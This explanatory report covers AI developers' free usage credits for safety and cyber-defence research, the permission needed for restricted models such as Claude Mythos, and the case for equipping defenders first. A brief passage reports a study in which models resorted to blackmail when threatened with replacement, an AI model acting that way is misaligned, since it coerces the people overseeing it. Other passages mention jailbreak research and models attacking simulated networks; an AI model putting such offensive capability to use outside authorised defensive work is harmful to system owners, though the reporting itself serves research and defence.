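# Free usage credits for AI safety research and cyber defence, and who gets to study dangerous capabilities

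## How usage credits work, and why access also needs permission

Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) offer free or subsidised use of their models to AI safety researchers and to teams that defend computer systems against attack. They provide this as usage credits, which are prepaid allowances that the holder can spend only on running the developer's own models. Credits are stated in dollars at the developer's published prices. Amounts range from $1,000 for one researcher to the $1 billion that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, committed in September 2026.

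Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers $1,000 in credits to researchers working on AI safety and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). The credits pay for the standard Claude models, which anyone in a supported country can already buy.

The other grant is part of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for securing widely used software. In April 2026 the company committed up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to put the model on general sale, so participants received both credits and permission to run a restricted model, meaning one open only to approved users. The $1,000 grant carries no such permission, so its holder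 could not have spent it on Mythos Preview.

### What a credit buys

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A Claude token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens make about 75 English words in OpenAI's models, according to the company's *What are tokens and how to count them?*

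Researchers spend their credits through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the developer's computers and get the model's answer back. Because the customer never holds a copy of the model, the developer can count every token and can inspect and refuse requests. Digiday likened the billing to an electricity meter in *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026), and reported that metered use brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest came from subscriptions, which the $1,000 research credits do not cover.

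The list price is the published rate per million tokens, which is higher for tokens the model writes (output) than for tokens it reads (input). For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set rates of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with charges starting after the preview period covered by the credits.

Suppose a security team sets Mythos Preview to work on a large body of code, and in one run the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 0.2 million. By OpenAI's rule of thumb that is about 1.5 million words in and 150,000 words out. The run costs

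2 × $25 + 0.2 × $125 = $50 + $25 = $75.

At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 13 runs and $100 million would buy about 1.3 million. The $75 run is only an illustration, since a short question costs a few cents and a long search through an operating system could cost far more.

The cost depends heavily on the model. The table shows what the same run costs at the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on 31 August, and includes Mythos Preview's earlier rate for comparison.

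| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Cost of the run | Full runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | $25 / $125 | $75 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $30 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $15 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $6 | 166 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $3 | 333 |

Discounts let a credit pay for more work. Anthropic halves the price for batch processing, which suits work that can wait. It also charges much less for stored text that the model has recently read, which matters in long runs because each new step usually sends the earlier steps again. On Fable 5.1, stored input costs $0.25 per million tokens instead of $10. If 1.8 million of the 2 million input tokens were stored repeats, the $30 run would cost about $13. A credit's face value is therefore a rough guide at best to how much research it will pay for.

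### Why some uses need permission

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It is a zero-day if the software's maker has had no chance to fix it. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to break into or damage a system. A patch is a correction that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines where someone installs it.

Mythos Preview found a vulnerability that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, for 27 years. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers, who patched it. Mythos Preview also chained together several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

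An attacker would have gone through the same steps up to the moment of reporting. A capability that serves both protection and attack is called dual-use, and it is hard to sell the protective use alone. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose language model that is very good at computer security. Anthropic attributes this skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning.

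Developers instead use safeguards to try to control what people do with a model. These include refusals learned in training, automatic filters that check requests and answers, and account monitoring. Anthropic describes its own safeguards as layers, running from written policy and training through testing to enforcement while the model is in use.

The filters on Anthropic's public models sort security work by how likely it is to be malicious. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists ransomware development and mass data theft among the activities blocked by default, and customers cannot ordinarily apply to have the block lifted. Any customer may use the public models to review code, fix known flaws or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Between these extremes, Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis (taking hostile software apart to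 see how it works) and exploit validation (checking that an exploit does what its author thinks it does). Defenders routinely do both. Those who want to do so without interruption need verified access, which is permission that the developer gives after checking identity, purpose and security.

Only vetted organisations may run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and other customers cannot get access by paying more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards, which Mythos does not have, stepped in.

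### The two conditions together

To access a capability, a user must therefore be able to pay for it and have permission to use it, and may have one without the other.

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Can pay** | A Project Glasswing partner runs Mythos Preview on credits | A security professional with a working account asks for help with dual-use work, and the filters block it |
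| **Cannot pay** | A safety researcher with no budget wants to run thousands of tests on a public model | A safety researcher with no budget wants to study a restricted model |

The two grants address different parts of this table. The $1,000 grant helps the researcher at the bottom left, who already has permission and lacks only money. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* describes a very similar offer of up to $1,000 for publicly available models, under the usual usage policies. Neither offer does much for the researcher at the bottom right. Credits would move that person up a row, where they could pay for a model but still wouldn't be allowed to run it. Project Glasswing supplied money and permission together, which makes it easy to attribute to the money results that came from the permission.

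In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security professional, describes a case that fits the top right cell. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused one of Helton's requests with an error message about restrictions on cyber content. A usage credit would not have prevented the refusal. The message included a link for requesting verification and suggested using an older Claude model if the refusals continued. A few days after Helton registered, Anthropic approved the account for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities".

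Permission depends on the task and the model as well as the person. An engineer may be free to use a public model to search their own company's code for flaws, but need approval to test whether an exploit for one of those flaws works.

The two conditions are partly linked, because people need a paying account to apply for permission. Anthropic (2026) opens its verification programme to paid plans, API accounts with billing set up, and customers who come through linked cloud accounts and other platforms, but not to users of the free plan. A large budget does not earn an applicant approval.

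### Credits compared with cash

A company that gives usage credits keeps some control over them afterwards, whereas a foundation that has paid out a cash grant mostly does not. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), credits have no cash value, and the holder may not sell them, transfer them or get a refund. Promotional credits expire after a year unless Anthropic sets another date when it issues them. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) are much the same, and also let OpenAI suspend or terminate a balance.

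Expiry matters more for research than it might for a business, because hiring, ethics approval or a failed first experiment can delay a project by months. OpenAI's research credits expire after 12 months, and the company does not extend them.

Credits work only on the giver's own models, so they also influence what people study. A researcher with Claude credits will study Claude, whereas cash would let them compare models from several companies or rent computers to run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and modify it). This is no loss to someone who meant to study Claude anyway, but a field that depended heavily on credits would tend to study the models of the firms that gave the most.

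For security work, the biggest difference between credits and cash is that credits cannot pay staff. When a model finds a possible flaw, somebody has to check that it is real, write a patch, make sure the patch breaks nothing else and get it to users. For much open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, a volunteer does this work. Anthropic evidently saw the problem, because Project Glasswing included $4 million in cash to help maintainers respond to the change, according to its stated purpose. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security initiatives, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. At face value, the programme set aside $25 in credits for every $1 it gave these organisations in cash.

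Developers also tend to promise credits of "up to" a sum, as Anthropic did with its $100 million and OpenAI does with its $1,000. This maximum does not show how much credit the developer gave out or how much recipients used before it expired, so it is not directly comparable to a charity's spending.

If use of a model is exactly what the recipient needs, and the developer can supply it for less than the list price, credits still help the recipient more than a cash grant that costs the developer the same amount.

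### What a credit costs the giver

In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, which made it easier to estimate how far below list price the cost of providing credits is. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sets out the main figures. In the first half of the year, the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, so each dollar of revenue cost about 15 cents to serve. If credits cost the same, $1,000 of them would cost Anthropic about $146, and the whole $100 million for Mythos Preview would cost about $15 million. The $4 million in cash would then equal about a quarter of the cost of those credits, compared with 4% of their list price.

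These are averages over every model and every kind of customer, and a large new model such as Mythos Preview may well cost more to run. The 15 cents also leaves out the cost of making the models. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), in the Indian Express, reports that computing of all kinds, including training and research, came to 55% of revenue in the same six months. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), counted half of research and development as a cost of serving customers, a share it called arbitrary, and arrived at a margin of about 55.5%, which means a dollar of revenue costs about 45 cents. The reason to count some research and development is that models age quickly. Versions less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

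The right figure depends on the purpose. Anthropic would have trained Mythos Preview with or without Project Glasswing, so the training bill is a poor measure of what the gift cost. That depends more on whether the computers would otherwise have been idle. If so, serving one more user costs little extra, quite possibly less than 15 cents per dollar of credits. But when there is no spare capacity, each run on credits displaces one that a customer would have paid for, and the developer loses that sale. The loss could be close to the credits' full face value, or somewhat less if a cloud company would have taken a cut for reselling the model.

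Anthropic's own filing points to the second situation, describing a company that has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds supply, and this usually costs more per unit. So the common assumption that credits are nearly free to give does not fit Anthropic very well in 2026. It may fit better at quiet hours or for batch work, and it would fit better for any developer whose new data centres open before it has enough customers to use them.

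How much revenue Anthropic gives up also depends on whether the recipients would have bought the usage themselves. A graduate student probably would not have spent $1,000 on Claude, so Anthropic loses little revenue by supplying it. Several of the Glasswing partners are among the largest companies in the world and could have paid the list price. For them the credits are closer to a discount, and Anthropic forgoes revenue it might have had.

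The $100 million is small next to Anthropic's other spending on computing, even at full face value. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude for the general public cost the company at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Why older capabilities become cheap and the newest do not

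Credits might seem a temporary need if the price of AI is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the rate. Across five benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance), the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

Their main example is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it at an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

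Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that put the yearly fall at about 3-fold on one mathematics test and about 24-fold on another. It also cites a separate analysis with a range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their own numbers as exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what people pay to get work done. Their five tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the results are indirect evidence about the cost of finding vulnerabilities.

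The estimate holds the score fixed and lets the model change. A buyer who instead always takes the newest model in a class may not pay less per token. On Anthropic's rate card, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 all cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, although each new version was more capable. Old models do not necessarily get cheaper either. Sonnet 4.5 was still listed at $3 and $15 after Sonnet 5 had arrived at $2 and $10. An old level of performance does get cheaper, often through a newer and smaller model.

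A new level of performance is expensive at first. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score initially falls by 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Newer models may also use more tokens on the same job. Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper per token than Fable 5.1, but CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, cites independent testing in which a task at the highest effort setting cost about twice as much on the newer model. This implies that it used around two and a half times as many tokens.

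How far a $1,000 credit goes depends on the research. Repeating last year's experiment with a model of the same ability may cost a tenth as much or less. But studying the most capable models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, stays expensive while those models are new.

Falling prices also do not remove the need for permission. The list price of Anthropic's restricted models fell 68% between April and November 2026, from $25 and $125 to $8 and $40. At the new rate the $75 run would cost $24, but an organisation would still need Anthropic's approval to start it.

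## Credits for safety researchers

Safety researchers apply for free use of Claude through an online form that asks about their team and research topic. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and adds $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases, to each approved applicant's API account. Researchers can then start experiments immediately, because the standard models need no special permission.

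Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, and sometimes thousands in a single week. It replies only to the applicants it approves, so the rest have to take silence as a rejection. It reserves the right to reject an application for any reason and gives no explanations. An earlier version of the help page asked alignment researchers to email two or three sentences about their plan, with links to their most relevant work, and Anthropic promised to get in touch within a few business days. The company substantially revised the programme in July 2024. Silence is understandable at the present volume, but rejected researchers cannot tell whether the topic was wrong, the proposal was weak or Anthropic had too many applicants.

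### What Anthropic's grant leaves out

The grant covers only AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority, and only applicants in supported countries. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very small number of partners who test them before launch. The programme also excludes fine-tuning (training a model further on one's own examples), so recipients cannot use the grant to study how new training changes Claude's behaviour. Researchers who want to study certain retired models can request them on a separate form, but they pay the normal price.

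Recipients must still follow Anthropic's Usage Policy, and this is the rule that matters most for research on dangerous behaviour. Safety researchers often red-team models (deliberately try to make them misbehave) or jailbreak them (find prompts that get around their safeguards), and their requests can look just like an attacker's. Anthropic's enforcement team acts whenever an organisation's rate of violations passes a set threshold, and a study made up mostly of harmful requests will have a high rate by design.

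Anthropic names two ways around this. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process. If the request is approved, Anthropic labels the researcher's account as exempt. The other is the company's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which supports and rewards people who look for jailbreaks. A researcher who has no such contact and wants to study something other than jailbreaks, such as whether Claude will help with a harmful plan over a long conversation, may not qualify for either.

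Safeguards can also distort experiments that break no rules. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, ran Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. Fable's safeguards were triggered on 9% of the tasks, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place, so the combined score partly reflected Opus's performance. When evaluators counted refusals as failures, Fable's ranking dropped significantly, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data-retention requirement would have exposed its private questions.

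### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which also gives up to $1,000, runs on a slower schedule. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants can expect their credits about four to six weeks after the review ends. Someone who applied in early April, just after the March review, would probably wait until July or August for credits. The longest wait for a review at Anthropic is about five weeks.

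OpenAI requires applicants to have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or to belong to a nonprofit that does research. They must also be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. To prevent fraud, OpenAI checks that the applicant and the institution are genuine. Anthropic's help page doesn't list an affiliation requirement, so an independent researcher may have a better chance there. But OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply and is especially interested in those with limited financial and institutional resources, a priority that Anthropic's page doesn't mention.

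OpenAI also takes a wider range of topics, including fairness, economic effects and the ways people work with AI. Its application portal lists interpretability too, the study of what happens inside a model, and OpenAI explicitly invites proposals on misuse and red-teaming. Its usage policies still apply to researchers who study these, and the company describes no exemption they could get in advance. If it suspends an account over safety research, the researcher can appeal through the help centre.

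Some of the smaller rules could cause problems for the people OpenAI most wants to help. Credits belong to the account and institution named in the application, so researchers who move to another university, as early-career researchers often do, have to apply again. Credits also do not raise an account's rate limits, which cap how fast it can send requests. To qualify for higher limits, a researcher on the free tier must register a payment card, although OpenAI only places a temporary $5 hold on it.

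### What $1,000 buys

A $1,000 grant pays for many short questions. Suppose a researcher wants to know how Claude Fable 5.2 responds to thousands of variations on a request, and each test uses 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, one test costs 2.4 cents, so the grant pays for more than 41,000 tests. On the much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, it pays for about 333,000.

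Agents cost far more to test. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and each step adds to the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, collected published costs for several evaluations. The table combines three of these with Artificial Analysis's costs for testing Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam and on the full Artificial Analysis index of ten benchmarks. The Decoder reported the cost of the full index.

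| Evaluation | What one evaluation covers | Cost | Share that $1,000 pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 on the whole exam | About $2,200 | 45% |
| GAIA, at its most expensive | One agent on a set of everyday assistant tasks | $2,829 | 35% |
| PaperBench | One agent trying to replicate 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 | 11% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 on ten benchmarks | $9,940 | 10% |
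| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | 2.5% |

These are general tests of ability, and their costs vary greatly with the model and the software around it. The cheapest GAIA run cost $7.80. Prices have changed since the spring, and some of the older figures come from models few people would choose today. But the newest models are still expensive to test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, cost an average of $6.24 per task on a later version of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. At that rate, $1,000 pays for about 160 tasks.

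A single run may not be enough, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that performance on one customer-service benchmark could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the test required consistency over eight runs. Doing every run eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to about $320,000. Researchers can cut the cost of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more and keep nearly the same ranking of models, because a small subset of the questions largely determines the ranking. For agent tests, they can cut the cost by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5.

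Some of the costs have nothing to do with model use, so usage credits cannot pay for them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

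### Budgets inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. If that use were spread evenly over 24 hours, a $1,000 grant would last ten hours. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, and at that rate the grant would last about an hour.

This difference is recent and has grown fast. In mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 a day, according to OpenAI (2026), so a $1,000 grant would have lasted about a day and a half. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports a median of $1,500 a day by September. OpenAI has capped its outside grants at $1,000 since at least February 2025.

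Using list prices overstates the difference, because they are well above what it costs OpenAI to run its own models. The figures also cover all of OpenAI's research, where people use coding agents to write software and launch experiments, whereas an outside researcher may need a model mainly to study it. Still, an insider can give much of a project's work to agents, while an outsider on a $1,000 grant has to do most of it by hand or find other money.

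### Larger awards

The developers' fellowships come closer to an insider's budget. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and gives each fellow a mentor from the company and about $15,000 a month for computing. That totals about $60,000, or 60 of the small grants. Anthropic also paid each fellow in the groups starting in May and July 2026 a stipend of $3,850 a week, or roughly $65,000 in total. Even so, 20 working days at the OpenAI median would use $48,000, about three times a fellow's monthly computing allowance.

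Fellows work mainly with public APIs and open models, and money for computing gives them more freedom than credits would to study other companies' systems. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. The fellowship has few places compared with the thousands of applications for credits each month, but the two programmes require very different commitments.

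OpenAI's own pilot, the Safety Fellowship, started on 14 September 2026 and is due to run until 5 February 2027. It gives fellows a monthly stipend, mentors, computing support and API credits, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes both fellowships as part of a wider trend of large developers funding outside research.

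Universities also pass on credits from developers. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI distributes credits for Google Cloud, Google's rented computing service, and the University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute distributes Claude credits. Google also runs its own general research credit scheme. None of these three schemes is specifically for AI safety, and neither are the 10,000 free or discounted places on Claude that Anthropic announced in August 2026 for scientific research groups.

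### From an award to permitted use

A researcher who wins credits may need their employer's permission to use them. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, uses the term "authorization gap" in *After the Award* (2026) for the difference between receiving AI access and having an institution's clearance to use it. Lavinda looked for this gap in the public rules of access programmes and then traced one case at a US university.

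Lavinda considered 15 programmes, based on their public pages as of 19 September 2026, and kept ten, including the $1,000 programmes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the five excluded, two were general cloud-credit schemes from Google and Amazon whose pages did not explicitly mention AI, and three had passed their application deadlines. A codebook listed ten things to record about each programme, such as how long access lasts and who is responsible for its use. The saved pages were then coded twice with help from an AI model, each time without access to the other set of answers.

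Lavinda expected to find many hidden prerequisites, meaning steps that the eligibility rules did not mention and that a researcher could not complete alone. But both passes found only three across all ten programmes.

The programmes were much clearer about who could apply than about what happened afterwards. Nine of the ten stated eligibility criteria, but six stated no duration, and seven, including both of the $1,000 programmes, published no measure of how much credit recipients used or what research came of it.

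The coding covered only the saved programme pages, so a programme marked "no duration" may have one stated elsewhere. Anthropic's $1,000 programme is one of the six marked this way, but the company's general credit terms set a default of one year for promotional credits. Applicants can find this only if they know to check those terms.

Lavinda's broadest finding is also the least certain. In eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on the pass, the public terms did not establish a clear path from the award to its intended use without further action by an institution. The two passes gave the same code for only five programmes. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for the agreement that chance would produce, and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Here chance alone would give 31%, so

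kappa = (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.275,

which is low. Agreement was lower still on the number of eligibility conditions, at 0.231, but perfect on duration. Most of the eight or nine programmes also had the code "possible" or "unclear". Only one pass found a definite obstacle, and only in one programme, Anthropic's Team plan for scientists.

The university case appears to involve the same plan. The researcher, Lavinda, had received a workspace with 25 places. The university's policy required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data. The system created a ticket, but Lavinda had no substantive answer after 18 days and still had no reply when the paper came out.

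Lavinda therefore had a personal stake in the subject, which the paper discloses, and chose the case deliberately. One unanswered request shows how an award can stall but not how often this happens, and 18 days is not very long for a university. The $1,000 grants could easily have the same problem, since a rule that covers free software would presumably cover free credits. In a related programme for scientists, Anthropic requires applicants to declare that they already have any consent they need from their employer. Researchers have to get that consent themselves, and with OpenAI's credits the 12 months would be running while they did so.

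Lavinda suggests that programmes publish the share of awards that are used, how long recipients take to start, and how many projects are still active after a fixed period such as 90 days. Developers already meter every token, so at least the first two should be easy to measure.

### Whether the money influences the research

A researcher who studies a company's product with the company's money may go easier on it or choose questions the company likes. The best-known evidence comes from medicine, where Lundh and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. Standard assessments of study quality did not explain the difference.

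Drug company funding is only loosely comparable to AI credits. A drug company may pay for an entire trial, design it and hold the data, whereas a $1,000 credit pays for part of a project that the researcher designed. Anthropic's help page sets no conditions on what recipients publish. OpenAI asks applicants to review its sharing and publication policy before they apply. Anthropic's programme for scientists has more demanding rules, which let the company train models on what recipients send and receive, use their names and photographs in publicity, and interview them for research. But they give Anthropic no right to approve or delay a paper. A safety researcher who publishes an unwelcome result with $1,000 of credits risks little more than losing the next $1,000 credit, and can buy the same usage at the public price.

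So small credits probably do little to soften findings, but it is harder to say whether they redirect research. Anthropic chooses topics it considers high priority and does not explain its rejections. Without a list of awards, nobody outside the company can check whether proposals critical of Anthropic fare worse. A good test would compare the findings of funded and unfunded researchers who studied the same model, but the programmes would have to publish who received credits and what they produced.

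The fellowships create stronger ties. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape them with the mentor. Over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time. This may mean that the programme finds good researchers, but fellows who hope for a job there have a reason to avoid displeasing the people who might hire them.

Fellows have nevertheless published alarming results. In one project, they put 16 frontier models into simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's. In another, their agents found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. These findings are good evidence that fellows can report dangerous behaviour in AI models, but weaker evidence that a fellow could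 criticise Anthropic's own conduct, because the programme exists to produce research on such dangers.

Researchers who depend on a developer for permission have more reason for caution than those who depend on it for money. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that companies give outside evaluators access to unreleased models voluntarily, and that "you have to stay on their good side". Recipients of the small grants face a milder version of this pressure if they want to test for harmful behaviour, since one of Anthropic's two exceptions depends on an employee's support. Paying for Claude themselves would not help, because the Usage Policy also binds paying customers.

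## The argument for equipping defenders before attackers

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations in April 2026 so they could repair their software before attackers had an equally strong model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the benefit as "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities". OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted defenders, has the same purpose, according to the legal and policy site Just Security.

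The argument depends on four claims:

- Attackers will soon have similar capabilities, so withholding a model from everyone would not protect anyone for long.
- Defenders who go first can find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise use.
- Access for selected defenders does not leak so much that attackers gain as well.
- The subsidy reaches defenders who would otherwise go without.

The argument holds whichever side AI favours overall, because defenders should do better if they get a given capability before attackers do. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, such as that they need only one success, and nine that defenders do, such as that they control the layout of their own networks. Lohn considered how AI might change each argument and found no single answer.

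### How soon attackers catch up

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, forecast that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. The forecast period opened on 2 December 2026 and runs until June 2027.

When Anthropic made the forecast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as sceptics cited by Epoch AI pointed out. But OpenAI can put safeguards on GPT-5.5 and monitor its use. Attackers would gain more from an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards and run it in private.

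In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

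The estimate of four to seven months covers two leading open-weight models, and other Chinese models may be further behind. AISI also cautions that it does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, because that model and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps.

Later tests show that the gap depends on the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on tests that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes another test, which the evaluation company Vals ran in November.

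| Test, in 2026 | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench), July | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32, July | Kimi K3: 17 | Leading US models: 28.5 |
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym), August | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench), August | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
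| Breaking into two simulated networks, November | DeepSeek: 73% of goals | OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |

The ability to find flaws has spread faster than the ability to exploit them. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, the model in Anthropic's forecast. On exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, just above GLM-5.3, according to a social media post reproduced by Mediafax. The comparison is rough because different testers produced the two scores, but Anthropic's forecast looks about right for exploits and too slow for finding flaws. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

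The best closed models have improved too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with the closed models of its time and found the lag given in the title. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had their safeguards off and faced no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

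Each new generation of models can give defenders a new head start. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind the leading model can complete tasks about 40% as long.

Some critics doubt that Mythos Preview gave defenders much of a lead. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that, in June, researchers found that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 could match its bug-finding with additional prompting. The sceptics cited by Epoch AI also note that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. The first objection is more serious, because it suggests that anyone willing to put in some extra work could already find the same flaws. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its launch is a poor test of what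 attackers would do with a similar model they controlled.

### Whether early repairs prevent attacks

Defenders have some advantages once they know about a flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that maintainers have test suites, know how people use the software and have the authority to release a fix. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

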